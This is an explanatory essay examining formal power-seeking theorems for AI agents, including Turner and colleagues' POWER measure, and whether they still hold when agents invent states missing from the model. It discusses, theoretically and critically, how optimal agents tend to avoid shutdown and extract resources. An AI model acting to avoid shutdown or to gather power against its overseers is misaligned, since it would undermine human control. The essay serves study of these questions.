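# Power-seeking theorems and agents that create new options

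## What do the power-seeking theorems claim, and where do they fix the set of states?

Power-seeking theorems give conditions under which an agent that chooses well would, for most goals it might have, keep its options open or move to a position from which it can achieve more. AI safety researchers began proving them in the mid-2010s because the claim that advanced AI systems would tend to seek power had until then rested on informal argument. The theorems compare options by counting or rearranging the states of an environment, all of which the modeler lists at the start. An agent that can invent a technology or put up a building may reach states that are not on the list. How much we can learn from the theorems about such an agent depends on what they claim and which steps of the proofs use the list.

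The informal argument distinguishes final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it values as means. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that some means raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He called this idea instrumental convergence. His first example is self-preservation. An agent built to count the grains of sand on one island need not value its own survival, but surviving lets it keep counting. Bostrom credits the pioneering work to Stephen Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 of "basic drives" in AI systems. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, lists other proposed instrumental goals from this literature, including resources, information and open options, and observes that many if not all of them count as power.

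*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) distinguishes two claims in Bostrom's thesis, that a means would help with many goals and that agents will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The theorems below connect the two claims by assuming that a single reward function represents everything the agent cares about, including such scruples, and that the agent maximises it.

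### The model

Most later theorems build on one by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The paper models the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards. An MDP has a set of states, each of them one complete condition of the environment, and a set of actions. It also has a transition rule, which gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. A policy assigns an action to each state. A reward function assigns each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much the agent values later rewards. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, so an agent with γ near 1 values a reward in the distant future almost as much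 as one at the next step.

Turner and colleagues fix the states, actions and transitions and vary the reward function. They then ask how many reward functions make each behaviour optimal.

The running example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right, or shut down. Shutdown is a terminal state, so the agent stays there whatever it does. On the right, an entrance leads to a pair of states, and the agent can remain in either one indefinitely. The left side is the same, except that the agent cannot remain in the second state of the pair and must go straight back to the first. The agent cannot return to the start from either side.

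The proofs work with what the agent visits. Suppose the agent follows a policy π from state s, and give its visit at step t the weight γ^t. Adding up the weights for each state yields the visit distribution of the policy, a vector with one entry per state:

f^{π,s}(γ) = Σ_t γ^t E[e_{s_t}]

Here s_t is the state at step t, and e_{s_t} is a vector with a 1 in that state's place and 0 everywhere else. At shutdown, every policy has the same visit distribution, which puts all the weight, 1/(1 − γ), on shutdown. For γ = 0.9, that weight is 10. From a state in the right-hand pair, the agent can stay, move to the other state and stay there, or alternate, and each choice gives a different visit distribution. A policy's value is the sum of each entry in its visit distribution times the reward for that state. So the set of visit distributions available from s, written F(s), contains everything about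 the agent's options there that could affect their value under any reward function. The theorems can ignore dominated choices, such as alternating between the two right-hand states, which is never strictly better than remaining in the better one.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues take power to be the ability to achieve a range of goals. For one reward function R, the best value obtainable from s, written V*_R(s, γ), shows how well the agent can do on that goal from that position. Averaging over a distribution D of reward functions gives a measure for many goals at once, and after two corrections the authors arrive at

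POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_{R∼D}[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front keeps the quantity finite as γ approaches 1.

Let each state's reward be an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. At shutdown the agent collects the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. In the right-hand pair, the agent picks the state with the larger reward and stays there. The larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3. In the left-hand pair, the agent can be in the second state only every other step, even when that state is better, so POWER is between these two values, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). For a very patient agent, this is close to 7/12. More generally, a patient agent that can choose freely among n places to stay has POWER n/(n + 1).

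These figures depend on the distribution of goals, D. If D puts all the reward on shutdown, then shutdown has the greatest POWER of any state. A claim that one state is more powerful than another therefore needs either a reason to exclude the distributions that contradict it or a way to describe all distributions together.

### What "for most reward functions" means

The theorems define "most reward functions" using orbits. A reward function's orbit is the set of all reward functions that can be made by shuffling its rewards among the states. With three states and the rewards 1, 0 and 0, the orbit has three members; with 5, 2 and 0, it has six. An inequality holds for most reward functions if, within every orbit, it is strictly true for at least as many members as its reverse is. The same definition applies to distributions over reward functions, with orbits made by shuffling the states in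 the distribution. When a distribution treats all states alike, as in the uniform example, shuffling changes nothing, so the orbit has one member and the claim becomes an ordinary inequality between two averages or probabilities.

Turner and colleagues show that a state s beats another state s′ in this sense by finding a copy of F(s′) in F(s). F(s) contains such a copy if swapping certain pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every visit distribution available from s′ into one available from s. In the example, swapping the left-hand pair with the right-hand pair turns staying on the left into staying on the right, and alternating on the left into alternating on the right. The agent can also settle in the other state on the right, which it can't do on the left, so the right contains a copy of the left but not the reverse.

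The proof then pairs each reward function that favours the left with one that favours the right. If a reward function makes the left-hand pair worth more than the right-hand pair, applying the same exchange to its rewards produces another member of its orbit. Under this new function, the agent can earn on the right whatever it could earn on the left before, and can earn no more on the left than it could on the right before. The new function therefore favours the right. Different left-favouring functions have different partners, so they can never be the majority within an orbit.

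Two results follow from this argument, and both hold at every discount rate. First, a state whose options include a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER as that other state, for most distributions of reward functions. Second, if one action leads to a region that contains a copy of the region another action leads to, the first action tends to be optimal, provided that the agent cannot reach either region by another route. The paper acknowledges that exact copies of this kind are rare in practice.

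### Larger sets of places to stay

Their main theorem requires less. It concerns an agent that maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. This average depends on the share of time the agent ends up spending in each state, not on how it got there. In the simplest long-run pattern, the agent settles in one state for ever. In another, it alternates between two states, spending half its time in each.

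One theorem compares two sets of such patterns that the agent can reach from its current state. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and the states involved play no part in any other pattern that could be uniquely best, then for most reward functions the agent does at least as well to end up in the larger set. By a corollary, for most reward functions the agent also does at least as well to end up in one of the other patterns as to settle in any single state. Since shutdown is a single state with no way out, average-optimal agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who steps left into a ghost enters a "game over" state and stays there, while the other directions lead to thousands of patterns. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions on the states of the game, and nearly all of these functions have nothing to do with Pac-Man's score.

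"Most" means only at least half here, but the majority grows as the two sets become more unequal in size. Alexander Turner, the paper's lead author, shows this in a follow-up post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If the larger set contains n separate copies of the smaller one, each reward function that favours the smaller set has n different partners that favour the larger, so at least n/(n + 1) of the reward functions in every orbit favour the larger set. Suppose dying leads to 2 possible final states and surviving leads to 51. The 51 states can hold 25 separate copies of the 2, so at least 25/26 of each orbit favours surviving. Turner conjectured that the exact ratio, 51/53, also holds.

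The theorem is about where an agent ends up, and the route there does not always pass through the states with the most POWER. In an earlier post, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner imagines a person who can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school for a third career and still attend college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because it leaves all three careers open. In two thirds of the possible rankings of the careers, though, the best one requires college, and trade school would only delay it. An appendix to the paper describes a similar environment, in which the action that leads to POWER 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3 and the action that leads to POWER 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. The paper also does not prove that agents accumulate resources, but offers this as a conjecture for agents with γ close to 1.

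A share of an orbit also doesn't measure the probability that somebody will build such an agent. Turner and colleagues concede in a footnote that some members of an orbit may be likelier than others, and add that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad objects more strongly. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling those values makes robbery the better act, but nobody would conclude that he could easily have held the shuffled values. What an agent comes to value depends on its training, which the model leaves out. Turner has since gone further, in a 2023 note at the head of his post on the growing majority. He calls the post correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", arguing that reward functions are not goals and real policies are not optimal. These criticisms would apply even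 if every list of states were complete. Invention raises a separate difficulty, which would remain even for a perfectly optimal agent with a goal drawn at random.

### Where the list of states enters

The paper's first definition requires the sets of states and actions to be finite. The rest of the argument relies on the list of states at several points, and extending the theorems to new states would mean revising the argument at each of them.

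The reward function is a vector with one entry per state. In an environment with eight states, each reward function has eight entries and defines no reward for a ninth state. POWER has the same limit because it is an average over such vectors.

The shuffles also require a complete list of states. They form the group of all permutations of the states, so the eight-state example has 8! = 40,320 of them. A permutation moves rewards among listed states, but it can't add a state or assign a reward to a missing one. "Contains a copy of" means that one of these permutations does the matching.

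The transition rule assigns each state and action a probability distribution over the listed states, so no action leads outside the list. REACH(s, a) denotes the set of states the agent can reach after taking action a in state s, and every such set is part of the original list. As the agent moves through an MDP, the set of states it can reach never grows, because anything it can reach after a step was already reachable through that step. In this formalism, an agent can therefore preserve its options or lose them, but not gain new ones. An agent that builds a factory moves to a state in which the factory exists, and that state was on the list and reachable from the beginning.

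Finally, the meaning of "most" depends on the set of states. It compares the sizes of two sets of orbit members, and with finitely many states every orbit of a reward function is finite. Adding a state lengthens the reward vectors, increases the number of permutations and changes the orbits, so a majority in the old orbits does not by itself imply a majority in the new ones.

Turner and colleagues say that their results apply only to optimal policies in finite MDPs. They "expect the key conclusions to generalize" but do not prove this. Later work has relaxed assumptions other than finiteness. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the requirement that the agent be optimal, and Tarsney replaces the MDP with decision trees, though he too assumes a finite set of outcomes.

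One appendix comes closer to the case of an inventor. It describes an agent with 10 to the power 10^10 actions, half of which lead from the start to a left junction and half to a right one. From the left junction, the agent easily finds two final states. From the right junction, nearly every action leads to the same final state, and two more final states can each be reached by only a single action, which the agent has almost no chance of finding. The appendix therefore defines a second version of POWER, relative to the policies that the agent actually knows. With uniform rewards and a patient agent, this version is 1/2 when the agent acts at random, 3/4 when it knows how to reach three of the final states, and 5/6 when it knows how to reach all five. The junction with more power also changes, from the left when the agent knows of three final states to the right when it knows of all five.

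So the paper does contain a quantity that rises as an agent learns, but the agent is learning routes to states already in the model. The two hidden states have their own entries in the reward vector, and the modeller knew about them all along. A technology that neither the agent nor the modeller has thought of has no entry in that vector.

### Two doors

A small example shows how much can depend on a state missing from the set. A corridor has two doors, and each locks behind whoever goes through it. Door A leads to one room, and door B leads to two rooms joined by a passage. The agent can stay in any room indefinitely, and it is patient enough that only the room where it settles matters.

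The three rooms can be ranked from best to worst, without ties, in six ways. The room behind A comes first in two of these rankings and a room behind B comes first in the other four, so B is the better door in 2/3 of them. The pairing argument gives the same answer. For each ranking that puts A's room first, swapping its reward with that of each room behind B in turn gives two different rankings in which B is better. POWER is also higher behind door B (2/3) than behind door A (1/2). Turner and colleagues call this kind of situation a fork in the road and expect it to be reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

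Suppose A's room also contains a workshop, with tools and material for four more rooms. A modeller who knows about the workshop lists seven rooms, five behind A and two behind B. Seven rooms can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and one of A's rooms comes first in 3,600 of them, or 5/7. POWER behind door A rises from 1/2 to 5/6, while behind door B it stays at 2/3. For most goals, the agent should now take door A rather than door B, which reverses the result of the three-room model.

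The theorems' conditions hold in both models, and each conclusion is true of the states listed in its model. The corridor and the workshop are the same in both. The models differ only in whether the modeller listed what the workshop can produce.

Two new rooms are enough to reverse the result. If the workshop can make n rooms, A wins in (n + 1)/(n + 3) of the orderings, which is a tie with one new room and a lead of 3/5 with two. A further discovery can reverse the result again. If the workshop can make four rooms, and somebody finds a second workshop behind door B that can also make four, B leads by six rooms to five. A modeller who knows only that the list is incomplete cannot tell from the theorem which door the complete list would favour. In a comment under Turner's post on the growing majority, a reader raised a related worry that if a model describes one part of the world in fine detail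 and another only roughly, the well-understood part will outweigh the other in the count. Turner agreed, and left the matter for later work on agents that plan with an imperfect model of the world.

Thorstad uses the same sensitivity to object to the theorems. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Once Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could reach through its other options, and the theorems then imply that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that if the theorems' defenders accept this, the danger is easy to remedy, because designers can give their agents a Dreamland. If the defenders reply that a sensible agent would value all the Dreamland states about equally, they give up the kind of counting that their argument about shutdown depends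 on.

The reply partly applies to the workshop too. If the four new rooms were so similar to the first that every goal gave all five the same value, A would be the better door in only one ordering out of three, as it was before the agent built them. The figure of 5/7 holds only if the new rooms can differ in value, for the goals in question, as freely as the original ones.

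## What does it mean for an environment to have no fixed set of states?

Saying that an environment has no fixed set of states may mean that an agent cannot yet reach some of the states, that a description leaves some of them out, or that nobody could ever complete the list. These claims weaken the power-seeking theorems to different degrees.

### One screwdriver, three senses

Suppose the workshop behind door A has a screwdriver on a shelf and a sealed tin of paint on the bench, and the modeller has listed a state in which the tin is open. The agent can't open the tin with its hands, so it has to fetch the screwdriver first. Once it has the screwdriver, it can open the tin in one step, so it has gained an option in the everyday sense. But at the start it could already reach the open tin in two steps, so the set of states it can reach has not grown, and the theorems apply without any change.

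Now suppose the modeller thinks of screwdrivers only as things for turning screws. The model has states for screws that are in and screws that are out, but none for an open tin. A screwdriver in the workshop can still open the tin, and the modeller could add the missing state once somebody pointed it out. The gap may be in the agent's model, the modeller's, or both. A robot that plans with a diagram of screws and sockets may never consider opening the tin, though its designer knows it is possible, while a robot that learns by trial and error may find a use that its designer missed.

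Unawareness means that a possibility is missing from an agent's model, which is different from the agent giving it a low probability. An agent that gives the open tin a probability of one in a million can raise that probability when it sees the lid move, but an agent whose model doesn't include an open tin can't make this update. Unawareness reversed the result in the corridor with two doors.

The strongest claim is that no list of states would ever be complete. Kauffman (2013), in *Beyond Reductionism Twice*, asks whether anyone can name all the uses of a screwdriver. It can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or stab somebody. Tied to a stick, it becomes a fishing spear, which the owner can rent out for a share of the catch. If the uses never run out, a modeller can keep adding states without ever reaching a final model. Each new model might favour a different door, and there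 would be no complete model to check the answers against. One reply is that a large enough set of states would cover every invention, but it has to address Kauffman's reasons for thinking that nobody could produce such a set.

### The argument from biology

*No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (Longo, Montévil and Kauffman, 2012) compares evolution with physics. A physicist begins by choosing a phase space, the set of all possible states of the system. For billiard balls, it contains every combination of positions and momenta that the table allows. The physicist can write down this space before any ball moves, and Newton's laws then determine a path through it.

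This method can still work when the number of objects grows. In some problems in statistical mechanics, the number of particles varies, so the number of dimensions of the space varies too. Longo and colleagues point out that this causes no serious trouble, because physicists know beforehand what properties an extra particle can have. Only the number of particles is unknown, and physicists can treat it as one more variable.

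They argue that in evolution the variables themselves are new. Their main example is the swim bladder, an organ that lets a fish float at a chosen depth by balancing air and water. It evolved from the lungs of lungfish. Water got into some lungs, leaving a sac of air and water that could take on a function no lung had performed. Similarly, jaw bones of early vertebrates became the bones of the middle ear.

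Kauffman uses "the adjacent possible" to mean whatever lies within reach of the things that exist now. Swim bladders entered the adjacent possible once there were lungfish, and once there were swim bladders, a worm or a bacterium could evolve to live only inside them. Natural selection probably favoured the bladder because it helped fish to float, and the possibility of a worm living there was a by-product. Longo and colleagues say that the bladder "enables" the worm without causing it, and they conclude that evolution keeps creating its own future possibilities.

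Longo and colleagues go beyond such examples to argue that no algorithm could list the uses of a part, because the uses are indefinite in number and, unlike the whole numbers, have no natural order. That conclusion doesn't follow as stated, because a computer can list every finite string of letters, shortest first, and the list will include any use that somebody could describe in English. The harder problem is to tell which strings describe real uses. They argue that whether a part has a function depends on the rest of the organism and its surroundings, which are also changing, and that selection reveals the function only afterwards. A biologist 300 million years ago with a perfect description of a lungfish would still have needed to think of the right question to ask about its lungs.

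They also argue from size, saying that the universe would need 10^39 times its present lifetime to make every possible protein of 200 amino acids just once. This is a good reason to think that most complex things will never exist, but it doesn't show that the possibilities can't be listed. With 20 kinds of amino acid, there are exactly 20^200 such proteins, and a short program could print all their sequences if it ran for long enough.

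A fixed but very large set of possibilities may be enough to account for evolution. *Characterizing open-ended evolution through undecidability mechanisms in random Boolean networks* describes the biosphere as finite, with physical and chemical mechanisms that have hardly changed in about 4 billion years. It nonetheless calls evolution "effectively open-ended", because there are so many possible combinations of forms and functions that novelty is to be expected. The fossil record can show that new functions kept appearing, but not whether they came from a space too large to exhaust or from one that nobody could have specified.

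Kauffman extends his claim to the economy, law and culture, which would include human technology. Pessoa (2024), in *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems*, makes a related criticism of brain models. A standard network model begins with a fixed set of nodes, so the researcher has to name all the parts that matter before the analysis starts. Pessoa doubts that this is possible for biological systems in general.

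### Changes within a model and changes to it

If the trouble lies partly in the description, it helps to know how much of the description an invention changes. Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) classify novelty on this basis, and Banzhaf, Beslon and colleagues (2016) summarize the definitions in *Open-Endedness*. A model provides the concepts used to describe or build a system, and a meta-model provides the concepts used to build models, such as "object" and "relation".

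Variation is novelty within the model, where an existing variable takes a new value. If the workshop model has a variable for whether the tin is open, opening the tin is variation, even if nobody has done it before. Innovation changes the model by adding or removing a type of thing or a relation. A modeller who notices for the first time that a screwdriver can lever up a lid has to add that relation, and perhaps a variable for the lid. Adding an eleventh yes-or-no variable to a model with ten doubles the number of states from 1,024 to 2,048.

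Emergence changes the meta-model. In one example, a modeller who has worked only with things and their interactions now has to treat processes as basic items too. In another, a new level of organisation appears, as when separate entities form a larger whole.

Under this scheme, everything an agent does in a Markov decision process counts as variation, even building a factory. An innovation would require a new set of states.

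Banzhaf and colleagues call a system open-ended if it can go on producing innovation or emergence. *Towards origins of virtual artificial life* points out that this standard is demanding. An innovation enlarges the space, but exploring the enlarged space is again only variation, so the system has to keep innovating. Banzhaf and colleagues use the current model as the baseline. According to *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024), Tim Taylor, a researcher in artificial life, proposed in 2019 to use the model that applied when the system started. Taylor's baseline is more useful for a prediction about power-seeking, because people have to make the prediction with the model they have at the time.

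The same system can have a fixed set of states under one description and a growing set under another. In Conway's Game of Life, a computer simulation, each cell of a grid is alive or dead, and a fixed rule updates it based on its neighbours. A grid of 20 by 20 cells has 2^400 states, which the programmer could define in a sentence. But an observer soon starts to describe the grid in terms of blocks, which stay put, and gliders, which travel across it. Neither concept appears in the program, though every arrangement that contains a glider is among the 2^400. Banzhaf and colleagues count the appearance of such concepts as emergence in the observer's model. They doubt that such a simulation can remain open-ended, because its code cannot directly use gliders as components.

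Whether an environment has a fixed set of states depends on how its states are described. A physicist's list of particle arrangements might be fixed while an engineer's list of machines keeps growing. The list that matters for a power-seeking theorem is the one the agent's goals refer to.

### New to whom?

A different approach is based on how well an observer can predict what comes next, rather than on the model's structure. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness for a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, scientific papers or successive versions of a game-playing program. An observer uses the artifacts up to time t to predict the artifact at a later time T, and the loss ℓ(t, T) measures how bad that prediction is. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets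 two conditions.

The first is novelty. For every t and every T > t, there is a still later time T′ with

E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

If the observer stops learning at time t, there will always be some later artifact that is harder to predict than any given one. The second condition is learnability. For every T and all t < t′ < T,

E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given later artifact better.

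The novelty and learnability conditions each exclude cases that the other allows. A television that shows random noise is learnable at first, but once the observer has worked out the distribution of the noise, nothing further is novel. If somebody keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary distribution, what it shows may stay novel, but it isn't learnable, because earlier distributions don't help the observer predict later ones.

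Both conditions refer to the observer's predictions, so what counts as new depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo and AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's programs for the board game Go. The artifacts are the series of strategies that AlphaGo produces in training. Expert players find these strategies novel, because AlphaGo wins with moves that professionals would rarely choose, and the players can improve their own results by studying them. AlphaZero's style may eventually become too strange for an average player to learn from, and the program is then no longer open-ended for that player. An oracle that knew perfect play, and tracked only how often AlphaZero's strategies won against its own, would never find any of them novel.

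The Go example also shows that a system can be open-ended even when no states are missing. The rules of Go determine every legal position in advance, and AlphaGo can surprise an expert indefinitely, as far as the expert can tell, using only those positions. The definition also doesn't allow for an artifact that is wholly absent from the observer's model, because the observer needs a prediction loss for every artifact that appears. The definition measures surprise, which can occur with or without unawareness.

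Hughes and colleagues also allow for systems that are open-ended only for a time. They estimate that AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, stays open-ended for about a month of training before novelty begins to level off. The richness of the task space and the size of the agent's neural network limit how long it stays open-ended.

### Does unpredictability rule out a prediction of power-seeking?

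It may seem pointless to predict that an open-ended system will seek power if it keeps surprising its observers. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, come close to this view, writing that the products of an open-ended search can be so remote from its starting conditions that predicting them "may seem intractable". But they add that there may be higher-level regularities that people could predict and exploit. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, go further and call open-ended AI systems intrinsically unpredictable.

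Sheth and colleagues derive this from the novelty condition, assuming that a lower loss corresponds to a higher predicted probability. It follows that for any artifact produced after time t, the observer's model at time t gives some still later artifact a lower probability. They conclude that people cannot reliably foresee whether future artifacts will be safe.

The derivation is sound for individual artifacts, but it does not extend to every property that the artifacts share. Suppose a machine has a bent coin whose bias was set at random. It prints the result of one toss on day 1, the results of two new tosses on day 2, and so on. The observer's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the exact sequence. Later sequences are longer and therefore harder to predict exactly, so the machine meets the novelty condition. It also meets the learnability condition, because each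 day's tosses reveal a little more about the bias. The machine is therefore open-ended by the definition. Almost nobody could guess the sequence for day 1,000, but anyone can predict that it will contain 1,000 tosses, and after the first few weeks an observer can predict roughly what share of them will be heads.

A familiar reply to the unpredictability argument makes the same point with chess. A novice can't predict a grandmaster's moves, since a novice who could would play as well as the grandmaster, but the novice can still predict who will win. Likewise, AlphaGo was likely to beat professionals even though it played improbable moves.

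The prediction about the chess game depends on three things the novice knows. First, the grandmaster is trying to win. If she had taken a bribe to lose, her skill would make her likely to lose. Second, her record shows that she is much the better player. Third, the rules of chess classify every final position as a win, a loss or a draw, including positions no one has ever seen.

An open-ended system may have no complete list of states. Sheth and colleagues observe that a fixed reward function gives some basis for prediction, because high-reward trajectories are likelier than low-reward ones, and that open-ended AI lacks such an objective. The power-seeking theorems don't depend on knowing the agent's goal, but they can't adequately support the chess reply without a complete list of states.

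The missing objective is also less of an obstacle for some systems than for others. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish the incentives built into a search from the incentives of the agents it produces. Biological evolution favors survival and reproduction and has no further objective, yet it produced people with aims of their own, some of which lead them to use birth control. A search without a fixed objective could also produce agents with stable goals. The chess reply applies again to those agents, provided that somebody can find out what their goals are.

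Winning is a grandmaster's final goal, whereas power is supposed to be a means to other goals. Predicting that an agent will seek power is therefore more like predicting that the grandmaster will keep her queen. That prediction is usually right, because a queen helps in most positions, but a strong player will give up her queen when she sees a win without it, and a novice will struggle to foresee when that will happen. An agent that invents new methods may likewise find one that needs fewer resources than anybody expected, or one that needs far more. To predict power-seeking, we need a reason to think that power will remain useful across methods nobody has thought of, and a way to recognise power in situations nobody has described. The rules of chess let us recognise checkmate in any position, but POWER, as Turner and colleagues define it, applies only to listed states.

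Whether open-ended processes have regularities of this kind is partly an empirical question. Longo and colleagues have doubts about laws of evolution, but they note that octopuses and vertebrates independently evolved strikingly similar camera-like eyes. Ecoffet and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether evolution would turn out much the same if it ran again. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great damage without affecting the pest.

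Ecoffet and colleagues propose studying the question in simulation. A researcher would run an open-ended search for a fixed time, copy it, let the copies continue with different random seeds, and measure how far they diverge. The same design could test whether agents in most copies gather resources or control territory, even when their inventions differ. The researcher would still have to decide what counts as a resource in a world of unfamiliar machines.

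## Can one very large set of states cover every invention?

A defender of the power-seeking theorems can deal with missing states by starting from a much larger set, one that contains every physical configuration of the world. This set already includes every invention, because an invention only rearranges matter. The metal in the first jet engine was in the ground long before anybody thought of jet engines, and the laws of physics always allowed it to be arranged into one. On this view, the inventors found a path to an existing state through a fixed graph of states and transitions, and the theorems apply to agents that move through such a graph.

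On this view, the corridor with two doors shows only that modellers leave things out. If a model included every configuration, a later discovery could add nothing to it and so could not reverse its result. Nobody could write such a model down, but the defence doesn't depend on anyone doing so. There may be a fact about which door leads to more configurations, just as the number of fish in the sea is odd or even although nobody has counted them. Kauffman's claim that nobody can list the uses of a screwdriver doesn't apply to this defence either, because the set contains arrangements of atoms rather than uses.

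One of the earliest power-seeking theorems already uses a single, fixed set of states. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published it in 2015, and Thorstad (2024) describes their model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, each with its own fixed set of states. In their illustration, a region is a row of m bits, and each bit is 1 (unspent), 0 (spent) or X (disordered). The agent gains a unit of energy by turning a 1 into an X, and uses one to turn a 0 into a 1. With n regions there are 3^(mn) states, and nothing the agent does can add another. A factory would be a pattern of bits already included in those states. The agent can only gain energy, which lets it reach states it previously lacked the energy to reach. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent doesn't care about a region, and could do better elsewhere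 with what it takes from there, every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.

The defence has a drawback regardless of the number of states. In a fixed graph, a Stone Age toolmaker with unlimited time could already reach the jet engine, so a perfectly patient agent's POWER already includes the engine and doesn't rise when somebody invents it. An impatient agent can still gain POWER, because invention brings options nearer. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.00003, compared with 0.35 for a reward 10 steps away.

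### How many states does the world have?

The theorems need a finite set of states, and some physicists have argued that a system of limited size and energy has only finitely many. Entropy here means the logarithm of the number of states a system could be in. Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a system of energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R has an entropy of at most 2πRE/ħc, in units of Boltzmann's constant, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. If an object exceeded this limit, somebody could lower it into a black hole and reduce the total entropy of the universe, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. *The Bekenstein Bound, Topological Quantum Field Theory and Pluralistic Quantum Field Theory* concludes from this limit that a finite number of yes-no questions would be enough to describe such a system completely.

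Bao, Carroll and Singh (2017) argue for the same conclusion in *The Hilbert Space of Quantum Gravity Is Locally Finite-Dimensional*. In quantum field theory without gravity, every region has infinitely many degrees of freedom, or independent ways to vary. With gravity, exciting too many of them makes the region collapse into a black hole, whose entropy is finite and proportional to its surface area. They also argue against further degrees of freedom hidden inside the black hole, because those with little energy could become entangled with the outside and push the entropy over the limit set by the area, while exciting those with a lot of energy would make the black hole outgrow the region.

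*Quantum incompatibility of Born probabilities* (2026) gives the limit on the number of states as exp(A/4l_P²), where A is the area of the region's boundary and l_P is the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10^−35 metres. For a sphere with a radius of one metre, it would take about 1.7 × 10^70 yes-no questions to identify one state among that many. For the part of the universe inside our cosmic horizon, Bao and colleagues quote a figure of exp(10^122) states.

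These numbers are dimensions of a Hilbert space, the space of a system's quantum states. Even a two-dimensional Hilbert space contains a continuum of states, but no measurement can perfectly distinguish more than two of them. The physics therefore supports a finite model only if the agent's goals depend on detectable differences. The physics is also unsettled. Bao and coauthors acknowledge that some of their colleagues find local finiteness "obviously wrong" and that current knowledge doesn't allow a definite conclusion. One known difficulty is that a finite theory would lack an exact version of the symmetry on which special relativity is based.

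Even if one very large set of states covers every invention, an agent doesn't necessarily have a large number of options, because the theorems compare visit distributions that the agent can choose. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, an agent in a room where the air jumps at random among a thousand arrangements collects 1/2 on average, the same as at shutdown, and would do no better with a million arrangements. An agent in a room with a two-position switch collects 2/3 on average, because it can pick the better position. To apply the theorems to physical configurations, a modeller would need to know which of them an agent can bring about on purpose, and inventors add to that kind of knowledge.

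Finiteness also causes a problem for the phrase "most reward functions". Suppose a region has N distinguishable states, and each goal simply sorts those states into good and bad. There are 2^N such goals. An agent inside the region has to store its goal there, and *Quantum incompatibility of Born probabilities* points out that a finite region can't contain arbitrarily many distinguishable memories. It can contain at most N, so with ten states there would be room for at most ten of the 1,024 goals. For a sphere of one metre, the share of goals that an agent inside could hold is practically zero. A majority within a large orbit is therefore a majority among goals that agents inside the region mostly couldn't have. The same majority might exist among the goals that fit into a memory, but the theorems don't show it. Those goals follow fairly short rules, and shuffling the rewards of such a goal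 usually produces one that doesn't follow a short rule.

### A building without a top floor

If Bao and colleagues are wrong, or if an agent can keep spreading into new regions forever, the set of states is infinite and the count no longer works.

Picture a building with infinitely many floors. Door A leads to a staircase with one room on each floor: a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Door B leads to a staircase with two rooms on each floor, b₁ and b₂ on the first, b₃ and b₄ on the second. As in the corridor, the agent can't change staircases, it can stay in any room, and it cares only about where it settles. If the building had a top floor, however high, a room behind B would come first in 2/3 of the rankings. Without a top floor, the following exchange matches all of A's rooms with all of B's:

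a₁ ↔ b₁, a₂ ↔ b₂, a₃ ↔ b₃, …

Room a₁₀₀, on the hundredth floor, swaps with b₁₀₀, on the fiftieth. Every room on each side has a partner, so each side contains a copy of the other. The same swap turns every reward function that favours A into one that favours B, and vice versa, so neither door can have the larger share of an orbit.

Turner's rule about several copies breaks down too. With finite sets, if one side contains two separate copies of the other, at least 2/3 of every orbit favours it. The rooms behind B contain two separate copies of the rooms behind A, one made of the odd-numbered rooms and one of the even-numbered:

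a₁ ↔ b₁, a₂ ↔ b₃, a₃ ↔ b₅, …

a₁ ↔ b₂, a₂ ↔ b₄, a₃ ↔ b₆, …

But if we swap the letters, the same two lists show that A contains two separate copies of B. By the rule, each door would then get at least 2/3 of every orbit, which is impossible. The rule assumes that if every function on one side has two partners of its own on the other, the other side is twice as big. This is false for infinite sets. For example, each whole number n can have 2n − 1 and 2n as its partners, and all the partners together are just the whole numbers again.

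For a patient agent, POWER is also the same behind both doors. It approaches 1 as the number of places to stay grows, so with infinitely many rooms it is already 1 and a workshop can't raise it. There is almost certainly no best room, because some room further up always has a reward a little closer to 1. The agent therefore has no optimal policy, so the theorems, which are about optimal policies, don't apply.

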